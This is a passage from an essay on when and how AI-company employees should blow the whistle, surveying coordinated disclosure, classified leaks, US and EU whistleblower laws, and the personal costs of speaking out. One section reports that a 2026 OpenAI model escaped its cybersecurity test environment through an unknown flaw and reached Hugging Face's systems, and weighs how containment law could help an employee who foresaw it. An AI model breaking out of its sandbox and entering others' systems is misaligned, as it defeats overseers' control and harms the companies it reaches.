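An employee who has decided to give a warning should reveal only what is needed to get the problem fixed, start with whoever can fix it at the least risk, and go to the public last. Security researchers already work roughly this way, in a practice they call coordinated disclosure. Someone who finds a flaw in a program usually tells its maker privately and publishes after the maker has had time to repair it, often 90 days.

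A 2024 proposal would extend the practice to "dual-use capabilities", abilities of an AI model that could seriously threaten public safety but may also help defenders. Companies and outside testers would report them to a coordinator, preferably in the US government, who would pass serious reports to people able to reduce the danger. In one hypothetical example, a company discovers partway through a training run that its model can break into critical infrastructure. The coordinator alerts the government's cybersecurity agency, and officials and the company use the model to find and fix the weaknesses. A hostile country attacks with a similar model a year later but achieves very little.

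The proposal would work well for a company that wants to report a danger, but less well for an employee who thinks her company is causing one. She can't rely on executives to pass on a report about their own decisions, and a coordinator might not act on it. So she needs a way to reach the coordinator directly, and she should decide in advance how long to wait before warning the public. Ninety days may be fine for a weakness that nobody is exploiting, but far too long for a model that people are already using to plan attacks.

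In the skipped-test example, the engineer can show the board the whole log, because it already belongs to the company. If the board does nothing, a regulator needs the name of the test, the version the company released, the dates, and the release manager's message. The regulator doesn't need the test questions, which could help someone make a weapon.

If the regulator also fails to act, she can tell a journalist that the company released a model without repeating a safety test it had promised. She should think carefully before naming the test. If the release report lists eight tests and she doesn't say which one the company skipped, someone looking for help with a biological weapon learns much less, but the company can deny the story more easily. She could show the journalist the log and ask him to leave the name out. She can safely name the test once the company has run it and fixed any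 weakness.

Employees sometimes have to warn the public earlier. NSPE's board wanted the engineer to tell the tenants directly because they were in immediate danger and could leave the building. If a model were already causing serious harm and people could protect themselves by not using it, they would have the same claim to a prompt warning.

### Staff who do classified work

Google's 2026 agreement with the Pentagon covers classified work, and some AI employees have security clearances. A government's secrets have an authority that a company's lack, because in a democracy the voters choose the government that decides what to classify. Nobody elected the executives who decide what an AI company hides. Delmas therefore describes leaking classified information as "political vigilantism". The leaker crosses a boundary that a democratic state has drawn, in order to challenge how the state uses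 its power. She thinks this is normally wrong but that it can be justified under three conditions:

1. The state is hiding serious wrongdoing, or a policy that the public ought to know about and debate.
2. The leaker has tried lawful routes first, unless there is reason to think they would be useless.
3. She takes serious care to limit the harm, by editing the material and choosing carefully who receives it.

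According to Delmas, Edward Snowden, who exposed mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency (NSA) in 2013, did not go up the chain of command. But four NSA employees had used lawful routes before him and were harassed, and the government prosecuted one of them, Thomas Drake. Delmas thinks this gave Snowden good reason to expect that official routes would fail. He also worked with journalists who edited the documents. She is more critical of WikiLeaks, which published documents from Chelsea Manning without enough editing and may have put people at risk.

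Bellaby (2017), in *The ethics of whistleblowing*, objects that Delmas doesn't explain how to tell which secrets the public should know. He starts from harm instead. Intelligence agencies may keep secrets because they protect the public, so they lose that justification when they harm the people they are supposed to protect. An insider who sees such harm can have a duty to reveal it, and the duty is stronger for senior people, who know more and can do more. He thinks some of the strongest obligations in the CIA's torture programme fell on the managers at headquarters who directed it.

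Information marked secret is not always dangerous to reveal. Bellaby cites investigators in the 1970s who found that some departments had wrongly classified more than 90 percent of their information. But an AI employee with a clearance may see only a small part of an operation, and a detail that looks harmless to her could expose an agent or a weakness in a weapon. She therefore has more reason than most whistleblowers to consult someone who is allowed to see the rest of the operation.

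Suppose an employee learns that the military is letting her company's model choose targets without the human approval that officials promised. The public has a strong claim to know about the broken promise, but it doesn't need to know the targets or how the software works. She should first go to the Pentagon's inspector general or a congressional committee that may see classified material. Her next step depends on who is responsible. Bellaby thinks the public was the right audience for Snowden because the president, a secret court and a congressional committee had all approved the surveillance. If similar authorities have approved the targeting, she has a good case for giving the press an account that omits the targets and technical details. If one unit is disobeying orders, officials can correct it without publicity, so she should keep the matter inside the government.

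## What contracts and laws let AI employees disclose

An employee may be morally right to break a promise of secrecy and still be fired or lose a lawsuit for doing so. Her legal protection depends on what she reports, whom she tells and where she works. The First Amendment rarely helps because it restrains the government, not private employers.

### Dangers that break no law

Many of the dangers that worry AI staff are legal, but most American whistleblower law for private companies protects only reports of law-breaking. The United States has no single whistleblower statute, and Sayidali and colleagues explain that federal protections for private-sector workers generally cover particular kinds of wrongdoing.

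Some laws protect people who report danger, whether or not anyone broke the law. For decades, the federal Whistleblower Protection Act has protected government employees who reasonably believe they are revealing a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". Railway workers may report "a hazardous safety or security condition" in good faith, according to Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, describes similar rules for aviation and car workers. In most states, however, AI researchers can't safely report a dangerous model without identifying a law it breaks.

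Even this standard would not cover every AI warning. Coxon fears that companies are racing toward disaster, which is a substantial danger but not a very specific one. An employee would be more likely to get legal protection by reporting a particular model, test or security flaw.

### Federal rules on trade secrets and gagging agreements

The U.S. Code's *Economic espionage* chapter gives AI employees immunity from liability under federal and state trade secret law if they reveal a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law". Contractors and consultants have the same immunity. Companies must mention it in their confidentiality agreements. A company that sues an employee it failed to tell can't recover its legal fees or extra damages.

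The immunity can defeat a lawsuit over trade secrets, but it doesn't stop an employer from firing the employee. It doesn't cover disclosures to journalists or protect an employee who broke into files she had no right to open. It also requires a suspected breach of law, so an engineer who tells an official about a danger that breaks no law should leave trade secrets out of her report if she can.

The SEC rule *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations* (eCFR) forbids anyone to impede a person from contacting the agency about a possible securities violation, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The SEC can punish a company for imposing an agreement that impedes such reports, even if it never silenced anyone. The agency brought a record number of these cases in fiscal 2024, including one that ended in an $18 million penalty,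 according to Sayidali and colleagues.

An AI employee can use this rule only if the danger is connected to a securities violation. Suppose a company falsely tells investors that it repeats a weapons test before every release. An employee may report the false statement, and the SEC will then also learn about the missing test. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* notes that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act may also protect staff of listed companies, such as Google's parent Alphabet, from retaliation if their report involves securities fraud or a breach of SEC rules.

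Sarbanes-Oxley shows how much a whistleblower law's definitions can matter. Two senators who wrote its whistleblower section complained that the Labor Department's narrow readings had led to the dismissal of more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases. Many of the employees in those dismissed cases worked for a private subsidiary of a listed company, according to *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026). Congress extended the law to subsidiaries in 2010.

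### California

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code covers employees in every industry. An employee who has reasonable cause to believe that her information reveals a breach of law may report it to a government agency, her manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate (Justia, *CA Labor Code § 1102.5*, 2024). Her employer also may not punish her for refusing to take part in illegal activity. Counsel Stack's *California § 1102.5* (2026) shows that the same version is still in force.

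An employer that retaliates may owe the employee damages, legal fees, and a penalty of up to $10,000, which is less than the median Anthropic engineer earns in a week. The section also has an exception for trade secrets, so a company could try to discipline an employee for revealing one.

SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, added protection for some staff of frontier AI companies who report dangers from legal activities. According to the text at FindLaw, they may tell the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk.

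SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly. The harm must pass the threshold of 50 casualties or a billion dollars in damage, and it must come from a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaped human control, or committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. As LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out, a cyberattack that a person directs the model to carry out doesn't count, however large. Damage to property alone may not be enough to protect a whistleblower, because she must also believe the danger threatens public health or safety.

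This protection applies only to a "covered employee", someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. This definition could include most people whose work involves safety or security, or only a small team, and LawAI expects that a court may have to decide. The law also applies only to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. In January 2026, only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to qualify, though others may have crossed the threshold since.

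Legislators weakened SB 53 shortly before they passed it. An analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53* (2025), lists the changes. Legislators removed contractors from the whistleblower section, although AI companies often rely on contractors to test models. They also cut the maximum penalty for companies that break the bill's other rules from $10 million to $1 million, and required companies to report some kinds of incidents only if they cause actual harm. A covered employee may still report a foreseeable catastrophe before it happens, so Winshell is wrong to say that the law protects employees only after harm has occurred.

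SB 53's transparency rules may help whistleblowers more than its section on catastrophic risk does. A frontier company with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. Breaking these rules is illegal, so section 1102.5 protects any employee who reports a breach to the government. She can identify a breach by comparing what the company promised with what it did, without estimating how many people might die.

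This probably protects the engineer in the skipped-test example. If her company's framework includes the promise to test before every major release, she can tell the attorney general that the company seems to have broken it. Her work on safety tests probably also makes her a covered employee. SB 53 requires large companies to give covered employees an anonymous internal channel, update them monthly on their reports, and share the reports with directors at least once a quarter. The directors should therefore see her report even if she never writes to them, but that could take three months, far longer than the nine days the missing test takes.

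If a company punished an employee who had made a report, she would have to show that the report contributed to its decision. The company would need clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished her anyway. A judge could also order temporary relief while the case continued, and would have to consider whether her treatment might frighten other employees into silence. LawAI worries that the law doesn't guarantee confidentiality to people who report to the government. But the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection says that the attorney general's hotline must keep a caller's identity confidential during the initial review, and that SB 53 exempts whistleblower reports from public records requests.

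### New York and Illinois

New York passed a frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, in 2025, but relies on its general labour law to protect whistleblowers. Section 740 of that law covers employees, former employees and many independent contractors. They may tell a supervisor or a public body about a breach of law, or about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. LawAI notes that serious harm to even one person can qualify. Before going to a public body, an employee must normally try to tell her employer, unless the danger is imminent and serious or she has another good reason, such as fearing that the employer will destroy evidence. If the employer retaliates, a court can order it to reinstate her and pay her lost wages.

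Section 740 also protects employees who refuse to take part in activities that pose such a danger. An engineer in New York who won't help release a dangerous model therefore has some protection even if the release is legal. Section 1102.5 protects an engineer in California only if the release would break the law.

Sayidali and colleagues describe New York as the exception among the states, but Illinois also protects good-faith reports of a substantial and specific danger, according to the statute that Bullock and Arnold quote.

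### Europe

The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive protects more kinds of people than any of these American laws. It covers contractors, volunteers, shareholders and job applicants, among others. They may report a breach of EU law in certain fields, internally or to an authority, if they have reasonable grounds to believe their information is true. They may also report a breach that has not happened yet but very likely will. An employer that punishes someone after a report must prove that it had another reason. Each member state sets its own penalties.

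Article 87 of the EU's AI Act extends the directive to breaches of that Act. According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference on AI risk, this protection applies from August 2026, and the EU AI Office launched its anonymous reporting tool in November 2025. The Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks and keep the models secure. An employee in Paris who reports that her company is ignoring such a risk may therefore be reporting a breach of law, while a colleague in Texas with the same evidence may be reporting something dangerous but legal. But the Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market.

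The directive doesn't cover Google DeepMind's staff in London, since Britain has left the EU. Britain's Employment Rights Act 1996 protects workers who report what they reasonably believe is a likely danger to someone's health or safety, though it sets stricter conditions for telling the press than for telling an employer or regulator.

### The proposals in Congress

Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Senate in May 2025. It would be the first federal law written for AI whistleblowers. The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report a breach of federal law, a security weakness, or a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. It would cover reports to managers, regulators, law enforcement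 and members of Congress.

Under the bill, an employee who won a retaliation case could get her job back and receive double her lost pay, plus interest and compensation. The company could not enforce a confidentiality agreement against a protected report or force the dispute into private arbitration. LawAI judged the bill favourably, mainly because employees would no longer have to show that their company had broken a law.

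In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The original bill already covers contractors, although Sayidali and colleagues credit the amendment with adding them. Congress was still debating AI chip controls for the defence bill on 3 December, according to The Washington Sun, so the amendment had not yet become law.

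The Great American AI Act, a broad bipartisan draft, has its own whistleblower section. It appears to be the draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). If Congress overrode state AI laws without exempting whistleblower protections, the new federal protections could replace those that SB 53 gives AI employees in California. In September, Senate negotiators were working on another bill that would also override state laws. They had not yet published its text, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). None of these proposals appears to have become law by early December 2026.

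Some supporters of Grassley's bill want changes. Gitau and colleagues object most strongly to the phrase "failure to appropriately respond". An employee would have to prove both that a danger existed and that the company handled it badly, and the company could point to a token measure as its response. One possible reason to keep the phrase is that every frontier model carries some danger, which a company may be managing well. But New York protects reports of danger without such a condition, so Congress could probably drop the phrase safely.

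The bill also wouldn't protect an employee who reports a breach of a state law such as SB 53 or refuses an illegal order. It would leave out staff of independent evaluators, who may see a company's unreleased models but don't work for it. For example, it would protect Joe Benton for reporting what he learned as an Anthropic employee, but probably not for reporting what he learns about the company at METR.

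The bill also leaves employees open to pressure before and after they speak. It would make some confidentiality agreements unenforceable, but it wouldn't punish a company for using them. In March 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that broad agreements discourage reports even when no court would enforce them, because employees don't know they are unenforceable. The bill doesn't mention equity, and a California court has held that stock options are not wages, so "double back pay" might omit half of what an AI engineer earns. The bill doesn't protect visas either, so the engineer in the skipped-test example could have to leave the country before she won her case. Gitau and colleagues propose letting an employee in her position stay and work for up to two years, with renewals while her complaint is pending.

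### An employee who foresees a break-out

In 2026 an OpenAI model escaped its test environment during cybersecurity tests through a previously unknown flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. Suppose an OpenAI engineer in California had noticed a month earlier that the test environment was weak, and had told the attorney general that a model might escape and break into another company's systems.

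Section 1102.5 would protect her only if she reasonably believed that her information revealed a violation of the law. A weak test environment isn't necessarily illegal, and the break-in had not happened yet. Her best argument would be that OpenAI had promised stronger containment in its published framework, because SB 53 would make breaking that promise illegal.

SB 53's catastrophic-risk section covers the kind of danger she foresaw, but that danger was probably too small to qualify. The section lists autonomous cyberattacks, but a break-in at one company would be unlikely to injure more than 50 people or cause a billion dollars in damage. She might argue that a model skilled at hacking could go on to attack hospitals or power stations. That argument might be reasonable, but she would be risking her job if she relied on a court to agree.

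The table shows how she would fare under each rule. The rows for other places assume that she works there.

| Rule | In force? | Would it protect her report to the government? | Are contractors covered? | Is the press covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade secret immunity | Yes | Only from a trade secret lawsuit, and only if she suspects a breach of law | Yes | No |
| SEC rule | Yes | Only if she reports a possible securities violation to the SEC | Yes | No |
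| California section 1102.5 | Yes | If she reasonably believes OpenAI broke a law, such as the duty to follow its framework | No | No |
| SB 53's catastrophic-risk section | Yes | If she has a safety role and the danger is large enough | No | No |
| New York section 740 | Yes | If the danger threatens public health or safety | Many are | No |
| EU directive and AI Act | Yes | If the Act applies to a model still in testing | Yes | Under conditions |
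| AI Whistleblower Protection Act or the defence amendment | No | Probably, if OpenAI failed to respond appropriately | Yes | No |
| Great American AI Act | No | Depends on the final text | Depends on the final text | Depends on the final text |

The email that the two OpenAI employees sent executives about weak security is a real example of such a warning. California law treats managers as proper recipients, but the employees would have faced the same difficulty over whether what they reported was illegal or catastrophic. Grassley's bill would have given them a much stronger case, because OpenAI would have struggled to defend keeping to its release schedule as an appropriate response.

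Congress could also help such employees by making weak containment illegal. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that, after the break-in, Representative Suhas Subramanyam pushed to add containment language to another bill, the FRONTIER Act. If the law required companies to contain models under test, section 1102.5 would protect an employee who reported a weak test environment, because she would be reporting a breach of law. This would not require a new whistleblower statute.

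### Telling the press

Speaking to the press is the least protected way for an AI employee to give a warning. No American rule in the table protects it, even when the danger is imminent and every official channel has failed. Grassley's bill doesn't mention disclosures to the press.

Federal employees have more legal protection when they go public. In 2003 Robert MacLean, an air marshal, told a reporter that the government was cancelling marshals' missions on long flights to save money during a hijacking alert. The government fired him. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that whistleblower law could protect his disclosure because no statute had specifically prohibited it. American law therefore has some precedent for protecting people who go public, although Gitau and colleagues call such protection unprecedented.

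They propose protecting an AI employee who goes public if official channels have failed to act in a reasonable time, if the danger is imminent and serious, or if she reasonably believes that reporting would be futile or lead to retaliation or concealment. The protection would not cover classified information. These conditions are close to the EU's. Companies could fairly worry that "futile" would excuse almost any leak, since many employees expect their managers to ignore them. Congress could reduce that risk by requiring an employee to give specific reasons for her belief, such as an earlier report that led to no action.

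Until the law changes, an employee who shares only her opinion with a journalist may not be breaking a confidentiality agreement, but a company that employs her at will can usually fire her for it. Once she has resigned, little except a non-disparagement agreement can stop her from sharing her opinion. Under American law, it is therefore safest to resign before speaking, as Coxon did. An employee who stays and shows a reporter a document takes the greatest legal risk.

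## How much an employee must sacrifice

An employee who wins a retaliation case may get back her job or lost pay, but often only after months or years without either. Whether she must speak anyway depends on how much she would lose and how much loss anyone can be required to accept.

### What whistleblowers have lost

In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies*, Ethan Beri and Mauricio Baker looked at what happened to 30 whistleblowers. They picked the cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers on Wikipedia and from the Government Accountability Project, a non-profit, and typically spent 90 minutes to three hours researching each one. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries, and nearly three quarters are American.

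Employers retaliated in 57 to 67 percent of the cases. Beri and Baker could not always tell whether the employer had retaliated, so they counted the unclear cases as no retaliation for the lower figure and as retaliation for the higher one. Between 20 and 30 percent of the whistleblowers lost their jobs unjustly, and at least four received death threats. Speaking up damaged the careers of 43 to 57 percent and helped those of 17 to 30 percent.

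Of the 30 whistleblowers, at least 87 percent acted partly for moral reasons, but a third or more also had a grudge, and about a quarter stood to gain financially. An employee's grudge is therefore very weak evidence about whether her warning is sincere. Only four sought anonymity, and two of them later lost it.

These figures may not fit AI employees closely. The lists favour famous cases and leave out most problems that managers quietly fixed, so the usual rate of retaliation may be much lower. But they also leave out people whose employers forced them out before anyone heard the warning. The sample is also so small that, even if the selection had been unbiased, 17 cases of retaliation out of 30 would be compatible with a true rate from about 39 to 73 percent.

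Older research found worse outcomes. Bouville cites a 1999 study in which two thirds of the whistleblowers interviewed lost their jobs or had to retire, and about as many had severe financial problems. More than half had family problems, and 84 percent suffered severe depression or anxiety. Whistleblowers who agree to such interviews may have suffered more than most. But in a separate study of 26 whistleblowers in the drug industry, half reported stress-related health problems such as insomnia and panic attacks, so an employee deciding whether to speak should expect personal as well as financial harm.

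### What AI employees stand to lose

For most AI staff, the largest sum at risk is unvested equity. According to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, Jacob Coxon left Anthropic after four months, and staff must stay for six before any of their shares vest. At the median engineer's rate of pay, his first six months of shares would have been worth roughly $120,000 to $160,000, and he also gave up the shares that would have vested later. He said he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He kept his equity in OpenAI, which made leaving easier to afford but also left him with a stake in a rival. However, *Fortune* reported that he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", so it seems unlikely that he issued his warning to profit from that stake.

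Employees who own vested shares may still have little cash. While Anthropic was private, its staff depended on the company to arrange sales. The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month* describes an early buyback in which people who had worked there for at least two years could sell up to a fifth of their shares, for no more than $2 million per person. Former staff could also take part. According to Negi's *Anthropic IPO & Cap Table* (2026), Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Newly listed companies usually stop staff from selling for some months, but a long-serving employee can then turn her shares into savings without her employer's help. That should make it easier for her to speak, though it does not help a colleague whose shares have not vested.

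Dismissal could also harm an AI researcher's career more than most engineers', because only a few companies train frontier models. Beri and Baker describe the industry as relatively tight-knit and think whistleblowers in it may lose friends and standing as well as work. The public evidence so far is mixed. Two former OpenAI employees who signed the right-to-warn letter now work at Anthropic, and Joe Benton went from Anthropic to METR. But these are sought-after researchers who revealed no secrets, and a junior engineer who had leaked a document might find that no large company would hire her.

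An employee who is dismissed after objecting may also have to defend their reputation, whatever the real reason for the dismissal. Ryan Beiermeister, the safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, was the vice president in charge of the team that writes rules and safeguards for how people use its products. She lost her job soon after telling colleagues that she opposed the company's plan to allow sexual content in ChatGPT and raising concerns about child safety. According to Futurism, she told The Wall Street Journal that the company's allegation of sex discrimination was "absolutely false", while OpenAI said her departure had nothing to do with any issue she had raised. Sayidali and colleagues think almost no one could prove that this was retaliation.

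Legal fees add to the loss. One whistleblower Bouville mentions said his came to more than $130,000. An AI engineer with savings could probably pay that, but someone a year out of university could not.

### Sixty days to find another sponsor

An employee on a work visa who loses her job can also lose the right to live in the country. A US rule in force since 2017 lets foreign workers in several visa categories, including the common H-1B, stay for up to 60 days after their employment ends, or until their authorised stay runs out if that is sooner. The rule also covers spouses and children who depend on the worker's visa. Shen (2026), in *Comment on NPRM to Eliminate Post-Termination Grace Period for Certain Nonimmigrant Workers*, explains that being allowed to stay during this period does not by itself allow the worker to take a job. A new employer must first file a petition for her, and an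 H-1B worker may then be able to start without waiting for approval.

She may not get the full 60 days. The Department of Homeland Security may shorten the period in individual cases. In July 2025 there were reports that it had begun sending H-1B workers notices to appear in immigration court before their 60 days were over (Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported* (2025)).

In September 2026 the department proposed abolishing the period. Workers would then have to leave as soon as their jobs ended, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration proposes ending H-1B grace period after job loss* (2026). NoticeWatch's *Eliminating the Discretionary 60-Day Grace Period* (2026) gives the department's reasons as tying a worker's status to the job that justified it and reducing paperwork. The public could comment until 10 November, and no final rule seems to have followed by early December.

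Shen objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, which represents employers who want to hire these workers. He argues that a dismissed worker's new employer would have to wait for a decision on the petition, a visa, and her return from abroad before she could start. The Chamber is worried about unfilled jobs, but the change would also discourage whistleblowing. An employee on a visa would know that an ordinary dismissal could force her family to leave the country at once, so a company would not have to threaten her.

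### How much loss a duty can require

The most demanding answer comes from the philosopher Peter Singer. In his 1972 essay *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, he argued that if people can prevent something very bad "without thereby sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance", they ought to do it, no matter how far away the victims are or how many other people could help. In his well-known example, a passer-by must rescue a child drowning in a shallow pond even if it ruins his clothes. The same principle would also require an employee to give up her career if doing so could save several lives, since a career is worth less than a life.

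Singer thought the strong version was correct, but he also offered a weaker one, which requires people to help only if they can do so without sacrificing anything morally significant. Losing a career surely counts as significant, so the weaker version would excuse most potential whistleblowers from speaking out.

The strong principle could require an employee to stay silent. Suppose the engineer in the skipped-test example would lose $560,000 in shares by going public and would save three lives on average, as in the earlier calculation. The charity evaluator GiveWell has estimated that the best charities can save a life for roughly $5,000. If she said nothing, waited for the shares to vest and gave away the $300,000 or so left after tax, she might save about 60 people. This argument does not excuse anyone who would keep the money, and it fails if the danger is much greater than three expected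 deaths or if she can report without losing her shares. Singer's principle therefore supports a duty to do the most good with whatever she can give up, which will not always mean giving a warning.

The comparison with charity is similar to Bouville's example of selling a house to help people who are starving. He adds that nobody can consistently call whistleblowing a duty and whistleblowers heroes, since a hero does more than duty requires. He therefore treats whistleblowing as a personal choice. But the two claims are consistent if the duty has a limit. An employee can be required to send a confidential report that puts little at risk, and be a hero if she does more than that and loses her home as a result.

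Samuel Scheffler proposed a limit of this kind in *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982). He thought people may give their own interests more weight than other people's, but not unlimited weight. If the extra weight is a factor *M*, an employee may refuse to act when

*M* × (her own loss) > the good her act would do for others.

When *M* is 1, she must give her own losses no more weight than anyone else's, which is close to Singer's strong principle. Scheffler did not say how large *M* should be, though how much she must sacrifice depends heavily on it.

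Liam Murphy, in *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000), argued that it is unfair to make people do more because others do nothing. In his view, nobody has to sacrifice more than she would if everyone did their part. If 30 engineers who knew of a danger all signed a warning, each would run only a small risk. If 29 refuse, Murphy's view does not require the last one to run the much larger risk of speaking alone.

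Murphy's view that each person owes only a fair share is attractive, because an employee whose colleagues stay silent has a real complaint against them. But suppose two people walk past a pond where two children are drowning, and one walks on. On Murphy's view, the other seems to have done her share once she has pulled out one child, even if she could easily reach the second. It is also unclear who belongs to the group that shares the duty. If it includes executives, an employee's fair share would be nothing, because executives who did their part would run the safety test and no one would need to give a warning. To get a sensible answer, Murphy's followers should count only the people who know about the danger and could report it.

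People who helped create a danger owe more than those who merely learned of it. A driver who knocks a cyclist into a river must take greater risks to save him than a stranger on the bank. Shelly Kagan's objection to Scheffler leads to a similar conclusion. If people may give their own interests extra weight in every choice, they may apparently also harm others for profit if the profit is large enough. To prevent this, *M* has to be much smaller when an employee helped cause the harm.

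### Three employees with the same evidence

Suppose three employees of the company in the skipped-test example have seen the test log and the release manager's message, and the board has refused to act. Each could report to the state attorney general in confidence. If that achieved nothing, each could give the story to a newspaper under their own name.

The senior researcher led the model's training. She is an American citizen with $20 million in shares that she is free to sell, and other companies would hire her immediately. The junior engineer works on the company's website and had nothing to do with the model or its report. He has $30,000 in savings and $560,000 in shares that will vest over two years. The engineer who gathered the test results has the same amount in unvested shares. Suppose her husband and two children live in the United States on her visa.

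An invented example shows how far the theories differ. A confidential report and a newspaper story would each do 100 units of good for other people. The story would get its source dismissed, a loss of 2 units for the senior researcher, 10 for the junior engineer and 40 for the engineer with the visa. The report would lead to dismissal one time in five, so the expected losses are 0.4, 2 and 8 units.

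The table gives the most that each theory requires, assuming that none of the three plans to give the money to charity.

| Theory | Senior researcher | Junior engineer | Engineer with a visa and family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singer's strong principle | Newspaper story | Newspaper story | Newspaper story |
| Scheffler, with *M* = 5 | Newspaper story | Newspaper story | Confidential report |
| Scheffler, with *M* = 20 | Newspaper story | Confidential report | Neither |
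| Murphy's fair share | Newspaper story | Confidential report | Confidential report |
| *M* = 20, but 2 for those who contributed | Newspaper story | Confidential report | Newspaper story |

On Murphy's view, if all three did their part, the senior researcher would speak publicly, because she would lose least, and the others would confirm her account in confidence. If she refuses, the others don't have to take her place, but they must still make a confidential report, since doing so would risk about as much as supporting her would have.

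Under every theory, the senior researcher must go public if the attorney general does nothing. She would be excused only if she gave her own interests more than 50 times the weight of other people's. Her duty is this strong because she is wealthy, she would be hard to dismiss as someone who did not understand the model, and she helped to build it.

In the last row, the engineer with a visa and a family must do more than the junior engineer because she helped to produce the misleading report, although she would lose four times as much. This result is uncomfortable, since her part was small and innocent. The release manager postponed the test, and someone more senior presumably approved that. She gathered results for the report, and her stricter duty should be in proportion to that. She can correct her part by telling the attorney general which version the company tested. If that fails, she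 has done what her part required, and it would be cruel to insist that she also uproot her children.

Bouville would be suspicious of the mention of her children, because he thinks people who don't want to lose their careers invent a duty to their families, which sounds better than self-interest. Sometimes they do. If the junior engineer said that his future children need the $560,000, his claim would deserve little weight. But the other engineer's children already exist, and they would have to leave their school and perhaps the only country they remember. Their interests aren't hers to sacrifice, so they count even on a theory that gives her own interests no extra weight.

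Since all three have the same evidence, the total sacrifice depends on who reports it. The public gets the same warning whether the senior researcher loses 2 units by giving it or the engineer with the visa loses 40. The engineer should first ask the senior researcher to make the report. Asking carries some risk, because the senior researcher might mention it to an executive. If the senior researcher refuses, the engineer still has good reason to report in confidence, preferably through a lawyer who can keep her name out of it. With a factor of 20 and no allowance for her part in the report, the engineer would be excused even from a confidential report, which seems too lenient when thousands of people could be at risk.

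### Whether high pay makes the duty stricter

Some people are paid to accept danger. A firefighter can't refuse to enter a burning building, even though a passer-by could, because taking that risk is part of the job he agreed to do. AI companies pay very well, but mostly because they are competing for the same few thousand people. No employment contract offers an engineer extra money in case she has to expose her employer. Safety staff are closest to the firefighter, since the company hired them to find and report problems. They accepted that this would sometimes annoy their managers, so they can be expected to put up with some hostility and a missed promotion, but they did not agree to be deported for it.

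High pay makes the duty stricter because a person with savings suffers less from losing a job, but this depends on how much of her pay she has kept. An engineer who earns $557,000 a year but supports her parents and has most of her pay in shares she can't sell is in a much weaker position than her salary suggests. Savings also don't extend the 60 days that a visa holder can stay in the country after losing a job.

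Losing unvested shares should also count as a smaller sacrifice than losing a home, falling into poverty or going into exile. If the junior engineer were dismissed, he would miss out on $560,000, but he could probably find another software job that paid far more than most of the people he was protecting will ever earn. The loss would feel like a disaster to him, since he has been counting on the money and may have planned to buy a house with it, but he would be giving up an unusually good future for a comfortable one.

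Much of the effect of high pay is to strengthen the temptation to stay silent, which is no excuse. Someone with a large block of shares about to vest has a strong reason to decide that the missing test was probably unimportant, or that it would be better to mention it next month, when another block may be about to vest. Coxon avoided this by leaving before his first block vested, when two more months of silence would have paid him well. An employee can't easily tell whether she is waiting out of patience or for the money, but she could ask herself what she would do if all her shares had vested yesterday. If she would speak, the money is probably the only thing stopping her.

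People who join a frontier AI company usually know that its work may be dangerous, so they can prepare. Suppose an engineer takes home $180,000 a year in cash. If she lives on $120,000, two years of saving will support her for one year without work. If a large mortgage leaves her nothing to save, she will be much less able to speak up, partly by her own choice. She still has some excuse, since few people plan their lives around being dismissed. But a well-paid employee who expects that she may one day have to object has a duty to the public, and to herself, to save enough money to do so.

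### Who should make it cheaper to speak

If an employee is not obliged to ruin herself to warn the public, then the people who can reduce her losses share responsibility for whether she gives the warning.

Her colleagues can often help at little risk. They can confirm her account to the regulator, sign a joint letter, or give her a reference. The wealthiest should go first, as the senior researcher should in the example. Colleagues who stay silent and benefit from her warning owe her at least this help afterwards. Those who move to other companies can also hire her, which would matter a lot in an industry with so few employers.

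Charitable funders could pay for lawyers and living expenses. Giving 20 people a year $100,000 each to live on and $130,000 each for legal fees would cost $4.6 million, about what eight median Anthropic engineers earn in a year. Critics might say the warnings were bought, and some people might make weak claims to get the money. A fund could limit both problems by replacing only part of what an employee has already lost and by having no say in what she tells the public. It could do little for someone who has to leave the country beyond paying for an immigration lawyer and perhaps a job abroad.

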